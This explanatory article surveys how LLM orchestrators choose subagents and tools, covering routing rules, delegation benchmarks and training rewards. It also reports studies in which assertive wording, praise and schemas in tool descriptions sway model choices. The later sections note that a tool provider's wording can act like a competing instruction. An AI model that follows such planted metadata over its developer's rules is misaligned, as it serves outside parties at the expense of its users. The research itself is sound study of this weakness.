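# How LLM orchestrators choose subagents and tools: learned associations and stated rules

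## How an orchestrator picks a subagent or a tool

An orchestrator is a large language model that plans a task and assigns its parts to subagents or tools. A tool is an operation that the model can request and that ordinary software carries out, such as a web search or a file edit. A subagent is a separate model session, with its own instructions and tools, that the orchestrator starts for one subtask. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the main session might start one subagent to search a codebase and another to review a change, and each sends back a report. Developers who build on such systems often write explicit routing rules that state which subagent or tool should handle each kind of task. How far orchestrators follow those rules is an open question, because the subagents' and tools' names, descriptions and list order can also affect the choice, as can habits from training.

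*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an orchestrator's actions into three types. The orchestrator can act directly, such as by running a shell command; delegate, by calling a subagent much as it would call a tool; or stop and give its final answer. Routing therefore involves deciding whether to delegate and to whom. An orchestrator can under-delegate, by doing tasks alone that it should have handed to a subagent, or over-delegate, by handing off tasks it didn't need help with. In the paper's system, the orchestrator composes a new subagent each time it delegates, choosing its instruction, context, tools and model. In Claude Code, developers can define subagents in advance, and the orchestrator picks one from a list. A rule of the form "send this kind of task to that subagent" makes most sense when subagents are defined in advance.

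### A request to change a login page

In a hypothetical case, a developer sets up three subagents named `security-auditor`, `code-reviewer` and `general-helper`, and writes one routing rule that sends every change to the login page to `general-helper`. The developer may have a good reason (perhaps only `general-helper` has permission to edit those files), but the rule doesn't include it. A user then asks for a "remember me" checkbox on the login page.

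Logins are a standard security concern, so the name `security-auditor` draws the orchestrator toward that subagent, while the rule directs it to a different option. The name may have this effect because of a learned association, which is a tendency in the model's weights to link a kind of request with certain names, wordings or actions. If so, the case is a conflict test, an experiment in which a routing rule and a learned association point to different options.

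### What the orchestrator reads

Before an orchestrator picks a subagent or tool, it receives three kinds of text. The first is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. The second is the list of tools and subagents with their metadata (each one's name, description and parameters). The third is the conversation so far, including the user's request and the results of earlier calls.

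The model receives all of this as one sequence of text. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template that the company's API fills in: formatting instructions, then the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt, and some configuration. OpenAI's *Function calling* similarly says that the definitions go into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on, and that developers pay for them as input. The line that introduces `security-auditor` and the line that states the login rule are therefore both text in the same sequence. Any authority the rule has must come from its wording and from the model's training to follow instructions.

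Some developers try to supply that authority through written instructions. The prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation among subagents, includes an orchestration rule that a later section on specified subagents "strictly overrides default delegation judgment". This rule is itself just prompt text, like the instructions around it. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends keeping such policies in a file named CLAUDE.md, which Claude reads at the start of every conversation.

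### Anatomy of a delegation call

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) sets out formally what happens next. The model conditions on the user's query and the tool descriptions, and generates its output autoregressively: one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on everything before it. When the output includes a tool call, the call has the form

$$c = \langle n_i,\ \mathrm{args}_i \rangle$$

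where $n_i$ is the name of a tool and $\mathrm{args}_i$ are the arguments. The model writes the name in the same way that it writes any other text.

Delegation in Claude Code is a call of this kind. The tool's name is `Agent`, and in the reference for its software development kit Anthropic lists the inputs: a short description, a prompt for the subagent, an optional `subagent_type`, and some optional settings such as which model to use. For the login request, the arguments might look like this:

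```json
{
  "description": "Add remember-me checkbox",
  "prompt": "Add a 'remember me' checkbox to the login page.",
  "subagent_type": "general-helper"
}
```

The routing decision is the string on the last line. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. Here, that code finds the subagent with the matching name and starts it. If the model had written `security-auditor`, the call would have been just as valid, because by default no component checks the name against the developer's rule. If the model had left the field out, Claude Code would normally have started its built-in general-purpose subagent, which is separate from the developer's `general-helper`.

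OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a slightly different scheme, in which each destination is a separate tool. An agent named "Refund Agent", for example, appears to the model as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The model still writes its choice, but as the tool's name instead of an argument.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) took the model's hidden state (its internal activations) at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over a few example requests for each tool, which gave one vector per tool. These vectors were enough to predict which tool the model would call. Adding the difference between two tools' vectors to the hidden state for a new request switched the full tool name in 56 to 78% of held-out pairs, across eight models. At the last layer, raising the output score of the target name worked at least as well. Requests that fell almost midway between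 two vectors were more likely to produce a wrong call. This suggests that the choice already exists in some form before the model writes the call, and that it is more like a competition between candidate names than a table lookup. A rule can affect the choice only by changing the model's internal state when the model reads the rule.

Developers can add a real lookup. In Claude Code, a hook, which is a script that runs before a tool call, can refuse the call or replace its input, and a deny rule can block a subagent by name. OpenAI lets developers write a custom handoff whose code picks the destination. Both companies also offer a setting, `tool_choice`, that forces the model to call a particular tool. This fixes the destination when each one is a separate tool, but forcing a call to a single `Agent` tool would still leave the model to fill in `subagent_type`. Anthropic says in its developer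 guide to subagents that an instruction about delegation "only steers Claude", whereas Claude Code enforces its numerical limits on subagents however Claude decides to delegate.

### The fields that vendors point to

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists three inputs to automatic delegation: the task description in the user's request, the description field of each subagent, and the current context. A subagent's file must have a name and a description, and every other field is optional. The file also contains the subagent's system prompt, but this loads only when the subagent runs, so the orchestrator has to choose between subagents by their names and descriptions. If the developer had written in the system prompt of `general-helper` that it handles the login page, the orchestrator would have chosen without that information.

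IBM gives similar guidance for watsonx Orchestrate, its product for building agents. Supervisor agents use descriptions to route tasks, and IBM treats names as part of routing too. It recommends short, domain-specific names and warns against generic terms such as "helper" or "assistant". By that standard, `general-helper` is a bad name because nothing in it refers to login pages. IBM reports no measurements to support this advice. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends narrow jobs and short, concrete handoff descriptions.

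Vendors also recommend written rules. OpenAI tells developers to use the system prompt to describe when, and when not, to use each function. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's described capability and the answer isn't already in context, and that developers can adjust this behavior through the system prompt. Even when a Claude Code user names a subagent in ordinary prose, Claude decides whether to delegate to it, though it typically does. Typing an @-mention is a more reliable way to invoke the subagent.

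All this guidance helps a developer whose descriptions and rules agree. In the login case they point to different subagents.

### Three influences that people lump together

If the orchestrator sends the checkbox request to `security-auditor`, at least three things could have caused this, so the choice alone doesn't show that training overrode the rule.

A learned association is the one that lives in the weights. The cleanest way to look for it is to take away the list of tools and see what the model writes anyway. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) did this with six open models, sampling each model ten times per request on a set of 300 requests. The resulting measure is prior strength, or how consistently a model names the same tool for a request when it sees no tool list:

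$$S(q) = \frac{\max_t n_t(q)}{10}$$

Here $n_t(q)$ is the number of the ten samples for request $q$ in which the model named tool $t$, so $S(q)$ is the share of samples that named the most frequent tool. With no list of tools to choose from, the models' average $S(q)$ ranged from 0.61 for Mistral-7B to 0.78 for Qwen-27B. In a second test, the models were given a tool's name but not its parameters, and the argument names they made up were also fairly consistent, with overlap scores of 0.57 to 0.71.

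This is decent evidence that such associations exist, but weaker evidence of how much they matter in practice. The models are small compared with those that run commercial orchestrators, and a model that settles on one name when it has no list might stop using it once it sees a list or a rule. Anthropic has also created such an association deliberately. It describes the definitions of certain standard tools, such as its text editor, as "trained-in" because it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact definitions, and it reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents.

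In metadata matching, by contrast, the model compares the request with the names and descriptions in the prompt, so it can choose a subagent that a developer has only just created. Matching is hard to separate completely from learned associations, because the model also learned in training that "login" is related to "security", and it uses that association when it reads `security` in the list. Different experiments can still measure each process. Renaming `security-auditor` to something bland, with everything else fixed, measures what the metadata contributes, while removing the list measures what the model learned in training.

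Position effects influence the orchestrator's choice independently of meaning. They come from the order of the subagents in the list, the place of the rule in the prompt, and, more loosely, what the orchestrator chose earlier in the conversation. Shuffling the list tests for an effect of list order. If `security-auditor` gets the request only when it comes first, the orchestrator chose it because of its position, not its name.

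### How strong is the claim?

"Associations beat rules" could mean several things, and an experiment that refutes one version may leave another untouched. To compare them it helps to have a measure of how far a rule moves an orchestrator's choices. Total variation distance is the share of choices that would have to move to turn one distribution of choices into another:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|$$

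In a made-up example, an orchestrator without the rule sends 80 of 100 login requests to `security-auditor`, 15 to `code-reviewer` and 5 to `general-helper`. With the rule, it sends them 50, 10 and 40. The counts change by 30, 5 and 35, which add up to 70. The distance is half of that total divided by the 100 requests, or 0.35.

**Rules have no effect.** If this version is right, the distance should be zero apart from sampling noise, so the made-up result above would refute it. This is an extreme position, and vendors don't act as if it were true. Anthropic notes that its Claude Opus 5 model delegates more readily than earlier ones, and when that model runs under Claude Code's standard system prompt, the software adds a line telling it not to call the `Agent` tool unless asked. Anthropic presumably expects that line to have an effect, but this doesn't show that it does.

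**Rules have an effect, but a conflicting association outweighs them.** The made-up numbers fit this version well, since the rule moved 35 requests in 100 but `security-auditor` still received more than any other subagent. The same orchestrator might follow a rule about spelling corrections almost perfectly, because no specialist's name suggests that work. Testing this version requires cases with and without a conflicting association, because a rule that fails in both may just be badly written.

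**A rule works only if it is specific and in the orchestrator's context.** "Send every change to the login page to `general-helper`" is clearer than "Use `general-helper` for sensitive pages", which leaves the orchestrator to work out whether a login page counts. In Claude Code, a subagent can act as an orchestrator by starting its own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A custom subagent starts with its own system prompt in place of Claude Code's, and a developer can also set it to start without the project's CLAUDE.md file. A login rule in Claude Code's system prompt or CLAUDE.md might therefore never reach the session that makes the choice. If that session then picks `security-auditor`, the developer needs to move the rule to where the session will receive it, because renaming the subagents wouldn't supply the missing rule.

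## Whether to delegate at all

An orchestrator first chooses whether to do the work itself or delegate it, and it may have a habit here that has little to do with what the subagents are called. If it adds the "remember me" checkbox itself, it breaks the rule that login changes go to `general-helper`, even though it hasn't picked the wrong subagent.

Each subagent needs its own context and uses its own tokens. Anthropic therefore advises against using subagents in Claude Code for small tasks, several edits to the same file, and work where each step needs the full output of the previous one. It suggests them when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. By that advice alone, an orchestrator should add the checkbox itself.

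Larger tasks can also suffer from too much delegation. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes an orchestrator that had to rebuild a program for highlighting log files. It started 17 subagents to investigate the program's behavior, assigned none of them to write the replacement, and waited for their reports. The run ended while the orchestrator was still planning the implementation, and the result passed 0 of 785 tests.

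### Measuring missed and needless delegation

*MS-Eval* measures both kinds of error. It contains 166 work tasks from eight settings, including course administration, online shops and academic research. For each task, annotators wrote an ideal plan that specifies when to start subagents, which kinds to use and what each should do. They judged that 89 tasks needed subagents and that an orchestrator could handle the other 77 efficiently alone. In one of the 89, a PhD student wants a spreadsheet and a slide deck about five recent papers. The ideal plan uses nine subagents: two look for material, five read one paper each, and two write the files.

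Let $D_{\text{need}}$ be the 89 tasks, $D_{\text{no-need}}$ the 77, and $D_{\text{del}}$ the tasks on which the orchestrator actually started at least one subagent, not counting a subagent that only plans. The under-delegation rate (UDR) and over-delegation rate (ODR) are

$$\mathrm{UDR} = \frac{|D_{\text{need}} \setminus D_{\text{del}}|}{|D_{\text{need}}|}, \qquad \mathrm{ODR} = \frac{|D_{\text{no-need}} \cap D_{\text{del}}|}{|D_{\text{no-need}}|}$$

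UDR is the share of tasks needing help that the orchestrator attempted alone, and ODR is the share of tasks needing no help that it delegated. Neither rate means much without the other, since an orchestrator that never delegates has a perfect ODR of zero.

### Eight models with the same instructions

All eight models ran in Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's open-source coding agent, with the same subagents, delegation instructions, and limits of 100 steps and two hours. The last column of the table compares each model's success rate on all 166 tasks with and without subagents available.

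| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Gap (points) | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −1.3 | −21.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 26.2 | +4.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 24.6 | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 22.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 30.9 | −4.2 |
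| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 32.7 | +10.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 11.3 | +3.6 |

GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 72 of the 77 tasks that needed no help, while MiniMax-M3 worked alone on 71 of the 89 tasks that needed it. Each model in the table over-delegates less and under-delegates more than the one above it. We would expect this pattern if the models differed mainly in how readily they delegate, and much less in how well they recognize which tasks need it.

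The gap column supports this reading. *MS-Eval* doesn't report the gap, but it can be calculated from the paper's two rates. It is the percentage of tasks needing help on which a model delegated, minus the same percentage for tasks that didn't need help. Random delegation would give a gap near zero, and perfect delegation a gap of 100. Six of the eight models fall between 22 and 33, even though their over-delegation rates run from 16.8% to 64.9%. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated so often that we can't tell from its choices whether it could distinguish the two kinds of task.

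Since the tasks, subagents and instructions were the same, the spread suggests that the models have different defaults for delegating. Sampling noise can't explain it, because a rate measured on 77 tasks has a standard error of at most about 6 points. Reasoning effort did vary, since each model ran at its vendor's default, which was medium for GPT-5.6-Sol and maximum for Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. But Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 had over-delegation rates 48 points apart at the same nominal setting, so effort is unlikely to be the main cause.

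The shared instructions tell the orchestrator to delegate a subtask only if it takes more than one reasoning step or more than one serial tool call, and produces something that can be checked independently. Most office work meets these conditions, so GPT-5.6-Sol could delegate almost everything and still comply. MiniMax-M3 could comply too, because "only if" permits delegation without requiring it. The rule leaves most of the decision to the models' defaults, so these results don't show habits overriding it.

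The wording of a request can also push an orchestrator to delegate. In the one task that *MS-Eval* prints in full, the survey of five papers, the user tells the orchestrator that "this is a multi-agent task" and that a single subagent must write each file. An orchestrator that does this task alone departs from the user's request as well as from the annotators' plan.

### Did those tasks really need subagents?

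The ideal plan is the annotators' judgment. Their two principles were to use as much parallel work as possible and to keep exploratory reading out of the orchestrator's context. Annotators who cared more about cost would probably have moved some tasks from the group of 89 to the group of 77, which would have changed every model's error rates.

They also gave each task one label for all eight models, although the value of delegation depends on the model. In a task about course enrollments, GLM-5.3 needed 36 steps alone and 23 with subagents, counting only the slowest branch of any parallel work. GPT-5.6-Sol needed 25 steps alone but 63 with subagents, because it started four of them and ran them one after another. The task's label favors delegation, which is right for GLM-5.3 but wrong for GPT-5.6-Sol.

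The labels don't predict success well either. Kimi-K3 didn't delegate half of the tasks labeled as needing help, yet its success rate rose by 10.2 points and its cost fell by $0.40 per task. Qwen-3.8-Max gained the same 10.2 points while delegating 59.7% of the tasks labeled as not needing help, though it cost $1.00 more per task. Even when DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the annotators' plans and followed them almost perfectly, it succeeded about as often as it did alone.

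Having subagents available can also change a model's behavior even if it doesn't use them, so delegation doesn't explain every gain. Across the eight models, the setup with subagents beat the lone model on success, cost or number of steps in 625 cases, but the orchestrator never delegated in 305 of them. Kimi-K3 had 130 of the 625 cases and didn't delegate in 89 of those.

The argument that models over-delegate is most convincing for GPT-5.6-Sol. With subagents, its success rate fell by 21.7 points and its cost rose by $4.20 per task. It failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, and *MS-Eval* traces 33 of those failures to errors that spread from one subagent's work to the rest. In one case, a subagent returned a summary with information missing, and the subagents writing the spreadsheet, the notes page and the emails relied on it.

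GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 154 of the 166 tasks and MiniMax-M3 on 25. This difference doesn't depend on how the ideal plans were labeled.

### Replacing generalists with specialists

*MS-Eval*, though, shows how far a different setup can move a model's default. It compared a general set of subagents with a specialized one on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The general set had a Planner, an Explorer that could only read, and a Coder that could also write. The specialized set kept the Planner but replaced the other two with four read-only researchers (for academic papers, company data, financial markets and the web) and two writers (for office documents and for outside services such as email and calendars).

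With specialists, under-delegation fell from 52.8% to 16.8% and over-delegation rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. The model delegated on 118 tasks, up from 49. With two options, total variation distance is the size of the change in either option's share, which here is 0.42.

The specialists made the model more willing to delegate on both kinds of task but no better at telling them apart. The gap between the two shrank from 38.2 points to 26.1. *MS-Eval* still ranks the specialized set as the best practical option because its overall score rose from 11.6% to 20.8%. Most of that rise came from a closer match with the annotators' plans. The average of the scores for success, speed and cost rose only from 42.9% to 43.8%, where 50% means no better or worse than working alone.

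The comparison can't isolate the effect of the specialists' names, because their roles, tool permissions and number changed too, as did the instructions. The specialized prompt adds a rule to "delegate to the narrowest matching profile" and includes new examples, one of which sends the reading of five papers to the academic researcher. The names may also have contributed, since a request to read five papers fits `Academic-Literature-Researcher` much better than `Explorer`.

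A third setup gives another reason for caution, because it produced almost the same shift as the specialists without using any specialist names. It kept the Explorer and the Coder but required the orchestrator to call the Planner first and then follow its plan. Under-delegation fell to 15.7% and over-delegation rose to 61.0%. The renaming test described earlier, which changes only the names, would show how much they contributed, but *MS-Eval* didn't run it.

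Anthropic warns that giving Claude too many specialists makes automatic delegation less reliable, and says most teams settle on a handful. The smaller gap on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is consistent with that warning but supports it only weakly, because so much else changed at the same time.

### Defaults that change between model generations

Anthropic's advice to developers suggests that how readily a model delegates by default can also change between models, and not always in the same direction. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a "strong tendency to use subagents" and may start one to explore code when a direct text search would be faster. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says that Opus 4.7 starts fewer subagents by default, and Anthropic says the same of Opus 4.8. Opus 5, as mentioned earlier, delegates more readily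 again. Anthropic lists subagent delegation among the ways Claude Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models.

These statements from Anthropic about its own models are qualitative and don't include delegation rates. Still, Anthropic can observe more usage than any outside benchmark, and it gains little by telling customers that a model wastes their money on subagents. The pattern is also consistent with what *MS-Eval* found across companies.

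Anthropic recommends opposite fixes for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. For Opus 4.7, it suggests spelling out when the model should start several subagents at once. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* offers a sample instruction to delegate only large, independent tasks, and never work that the model could finish in "a handful of tool calls". That is a much higher threshold than the one in *MS-Eval*, where a second serial call could be enough. A prompt written to get Opus 4.7 to delegate might therefore make Opus 5 delegate too much.

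Anthropic reports a similar problem with tools. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so forceful wording that once corrected underuse of a tool can now cause overuse. Anthropic recommends replacing phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" with plainer ones. If that is right, written instructions do affect tool use, but how much depends on the model.

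Readiness to delegate isn't always a fault. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as prone to overusing subagents, but in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, the ability to start them improved the model's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, by 2.8% over its best runs alone.

Products can also hide a model's default. In its June 2026 documentation, OpenAI said that Codex, its coding agent, started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that this policy ended the same month with version 0.142. Someone who had used OpenAI's models only in Codex before then would have had little reason to expect GPT-5.6-Sol's behavior in Kimi Code.

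### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Moonshot AI has described how it trained one such default. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its Kimi Team explains that an orchestrator in training can settle into doing everything itself, a failure it calls serial collapse. Delegating badly earns the orchestrator nothing, so it may never practice enough to delegate well. The team used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, with a reward in three parts:

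$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, which counters serial collapse. Alone, that reward would encourage the orchestrator to start many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The team gradually reduced the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end only the quality of the result counted.

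The team trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator received their reports like results from any other tool. The team did this because the final answer can be correct even when some subagents did poor work, and rewarding all of them together would reinforce that work.

The team limited runs by critical steps, the measure that *MS-Eval* later adopted for speed:

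$$C = \sum_t \bigl(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the number of critical steps in a run, $m_t$ is the number of steps that the orchestrator takes itself at stage $t$, and $s_{t,i}$ is the number that its $i$-th subagent takes at that stage. All of the orchestrator's own steps count, but only the slowest of a group of parallel subagents counts. If an orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage adds 11 to the total. Splitting up the 10-step job would lower that figure. Adding a fourth subagent that takes 8 useless steps would leave it at 11, so the measure rewards speed but doesn't penalize waste. The team used a separate reward to encourage economical use of tokens.

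The model learned to associate certain kinds of task with delegating, although its training prompts never included an instruction to work in parallel. The prompts set tasks such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. On WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, the finished system scored 79.0% with subagents and 72.8% without them. Subagents also cut waiting time on wide searches by a factor of up to 4.5.

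This doesn't explain the default of every Kimi model. Kimi-K3, a later Moonshot model, was among the most reluctant to delegate in *MS-Eval*, where it had to use ready-made subagents instead of creating its own. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026), a survey, found that K2.5 was the only commercial system in its pool whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator this way, and that even Moonshot hadn't published enough for others to reproduce the training. Any explanation of why GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 ended up at opposite extremes is therefore mostly guesswork.

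## How names and descriptions change the choice

When an orchestrator chooses which tool or subagent to use, it usually knows the candidates only by their metadata. Researchers can measure how much a description affects the choice by offering a model two tools that do the same job and rewording one tool's description.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested how the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model chooses it. They used test cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, each with one request and one suitable tool. To each case they added a second tool with the same interface and an edited description. They ran every case with the edited tool listed first and again with it second, to separate the effect of the wording from any preference for the tool at the top of the list.

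They compared the tools by correct usage rate, the share of cases in which the model called a tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. The two rates can add up to more than 100% because a model could call both tools in the same case.

Faghih and colleagues first tested one kind of edit to tool descriptions at a time on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Assertive wording, which urges the model to use the tool, had the largest effect, and GPT-4.1 used tools described this way up to seven times as often as the originals. Claiming that a tool was actively maintained also strongly increased its use, and mentioning companies such as OpenAI and Google made the models more likely to choose it. When a description combined several edits, both models used the tool more than ten times as often as the original.

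The team then tested the most effective edits against each other on 17 models. Assertive and combined edits were again the strongest, and maintenance claims worked especially well on proprietary models. Larger models and models that reason before answering were still susceptible.

These edits probably work in different ways. A maintenance claim gives the model information, though nobody has checked it, and a company's name can trigger associations the model learned in training. Assertive wording is closer to an instruction. As described earlier, the model receives tool definitions and the developer's rules as one sequence of text, so an orchestrator trained to follow instructions may also follow one that a tool's provider has put in a description. If so, the largest effect in this experiment comes from something like a competing rule and provides little evidence about learned associations.

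### Praise without information

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, isolated the effect of praise that makes no checkable claim. In each trial, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini received a request and two tools and had to call exactly one. Both descriptions gave the same account of what the tool did. One description could also include superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements or promises of happy users. Wang used a script to confirm that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities, and added neutral filler to keep the two descriptions about the same length.

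All four kinds of praise combined raised the praised tool's share from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. Superlatives alone added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, had about the same effect, adding 28 points for nano and 40 for mini.

Wang set aside three kinds of task until the analysis was fixed. On those tasks, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind of praise had a clear effect. That part of the study was too small to rule out moderate effects.

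Wang also tested two of Faghih and colleagues' edits on the same models. Assertive wording raised a tool's share by 49 percentage points for nano and 38 for mini, compared with identical descriptions. The combined edit raised it by 49 and 43. The effect persists in models newer than GPT-4.1, at least in small ones.

Models differ in how much sales language affects their choice of tool. In looser, exploratory experiments with longer sales text, DeepSeek-V3 chose the promoted tool about 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about two-thirds of the time. No single kind of praise had much effect on Claude. A "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool lowered its share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models.

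Whoever controls a tool's metadata can therefore write it to attract calls.

### Five tools that do the same job

Most developers don't write tool descriptions to beat competing tools. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences among real tools with unaltered metadata. They formed ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The tools in each group could do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. GPT-4 flagged tools that didn't belong, and the team checked the groups by hand. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that all five tools could answer and removed any that favored one provider.

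Each model saw every request five times, for a total of 500 runs per group. The team rotated the list between runs so that each tool came first once. In each run, the model wrote a short explanation of its reasoning and then made at most one tool call.

Total variation distance again measures tool-level bias, this time by comparing the model's choices with an even split. Suppose a model sends 60 of 100 weather requests to one tool, 20 to another, 10 to a third, and 5 to each of the last two. An even split would be 20 each, so the differences are 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15, which add up to 80. Half of that, divided by 100 requests, is 0.40, the share of requests that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. With five tools the measure can't exceed 0.8, the value for a model that always calls the same one.

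| Model | Tool-level bias | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 41% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 40% |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 31% |

These are averages over the ten groups. A model that picked at random would still score about 0.04 over 500 runs, so chance can't explain any of the averages. DeepSeek relied more on list order, and rotating the list spreads choices based on order evenly over the tools, so its low figure doesn't show that it was the fairest model.

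The averages don't show how much the groups differed. For geocoding, which turns addresses into coordinates, every model concentrated its calls on one tool, and some tools received ten times as many calls as others. The models spread their calls much more evenly among tools that identify the language of a text.

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3 235B also mostly favored and avoided the same tools, while the choices of GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA matched the others less closely. The first five models were trained by five different companies, so their shared preferences are unlikely to come from a quirk of one company's training. The models may respond similarly to the same descriptions, or their training data may overlap in what it says about popular services.

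How often a model chooses a tool also depends on which other tools are available. Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B subsets of two, three or four of the sentiment analysis tools, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. The amount of bias depended more on which tools were in the subset than on how many there were. Adding a fourth subagent could therefore change how an orchestrator divides work among the first three.

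### What happens when the text turns to nonsense

To find out which text produced the preferences, the team replaced parts of the metadata with random characters and repeated the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. They used total variation distance to compare each model's choices before and after the change.

Scrambling all the descriptions, including those of the parameters, moved Gemini's choices by 0.450 on average. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved them almost as much, by 0.419. Swapping only the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved them by 0.338. Giving every tool a random 20-character name produced smaller shifts, which varied more between groups. Scrambling the parameter descriptions alone had the smallest effect. GPT-3.5's choices followed a similar pattern but moved less overall.

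The averages combine very different outcomes. In one group, swapping two tools' descriptions reversed their popularity. In another, the unpopular tool gained a little, and the shares of the unedited tools changed too. In a third, the swap made hardly any difference. Descriptions therefore have a strong influence on average, but nobody could predict from these results how a particular rewording would affect a particular set of tools.

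With scrambled descriptions, Gemini's choices moved further from an even split, to a distance of about 0.42, and scrambling the names as well changed that distance little. When the names were intact, learned associations with them could have influenced the choices, and the same team found that extra training on text about one tool raised that tool's share. But associations with names can't explain a preference among random strings. The remaining clues were in the parts of the parameter definitions that the team hadn't scrambled.

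### Parameters as a clue

Newer evidence suggests that those definitions matter a great deal. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Developers often give these tools the same name but different parameters. Among 169 tools named `send_email`, they counted 78 different sets of parameters.

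They offered five 2026 models sets of tools that differed in exactly one field, for tasks such as sending an email or placing an order. The field was the name of the tool, the name of the server that provided it, the description, or the parameter schema, which lists the tool's inputs and how they are arranged. To separate the effect of the field from that of list order, they fitted a model of choice:

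$$\Pr(Y = i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

Here $Y$ is the position of the chosen tool. The variable $x_i$ is 1 if the tool at position $i$ has the more common version of the field (or, for descriptions, the fuller version) and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\gamma_i$ accounts for any advantage of the position itself. The coefficient $\beta$ is the strength of the preference for the more common or fuller version, which multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by $e^{\beta}$.

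With three tools to choose from, parameter schemas had the largest statistically clear effect in 19 of 30 combinations of model and task. Among the clear results, the median size of $\beta$ was 3.82 for schemas, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4. Descriptions that explained the parameters had a clear effect in 21 of 30 cases, always in the tool's favor. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29.

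The field names in a tool's schema can affect the choice. In an email example, the recipient fields of two tools were named `to` and `recipient_id`, and the models chose the second tool in 1 to 10% of trials. When the second tool's field was named `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35 to 51%. The requests contained email addresses, and `recipient_id` suggests an ID number. The gap disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field. The models seem to have based their choice on whether the information in the request would fit the tool, which is sensible.

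The two studies changed different things, which may explain why Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling parameter text alone had the least effect. They randomized only the explanations of the parameters, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure. The models also faced different kinds of choices in the two experiments. A small difference can determine the choice between otherwise identical tools, while real tools differ in many ways at once. Even so, when Li and colleagues varied all four fields together for the email task, schemas had the largest estimated effect in four of the five models.

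The result applies poorly to subagents in Claude Code. They all run through the single `Agent` tool, so the orchestrator can't tell them apart by their parameters. Names may also matter more there than they did in either experiment. Both experiments compared names for tools that did the same job, so the names gave little reason to prefer one tool over another. Neither measured the effect of names that suggest different jobs, such as `security-auditor` and `general-helper`.

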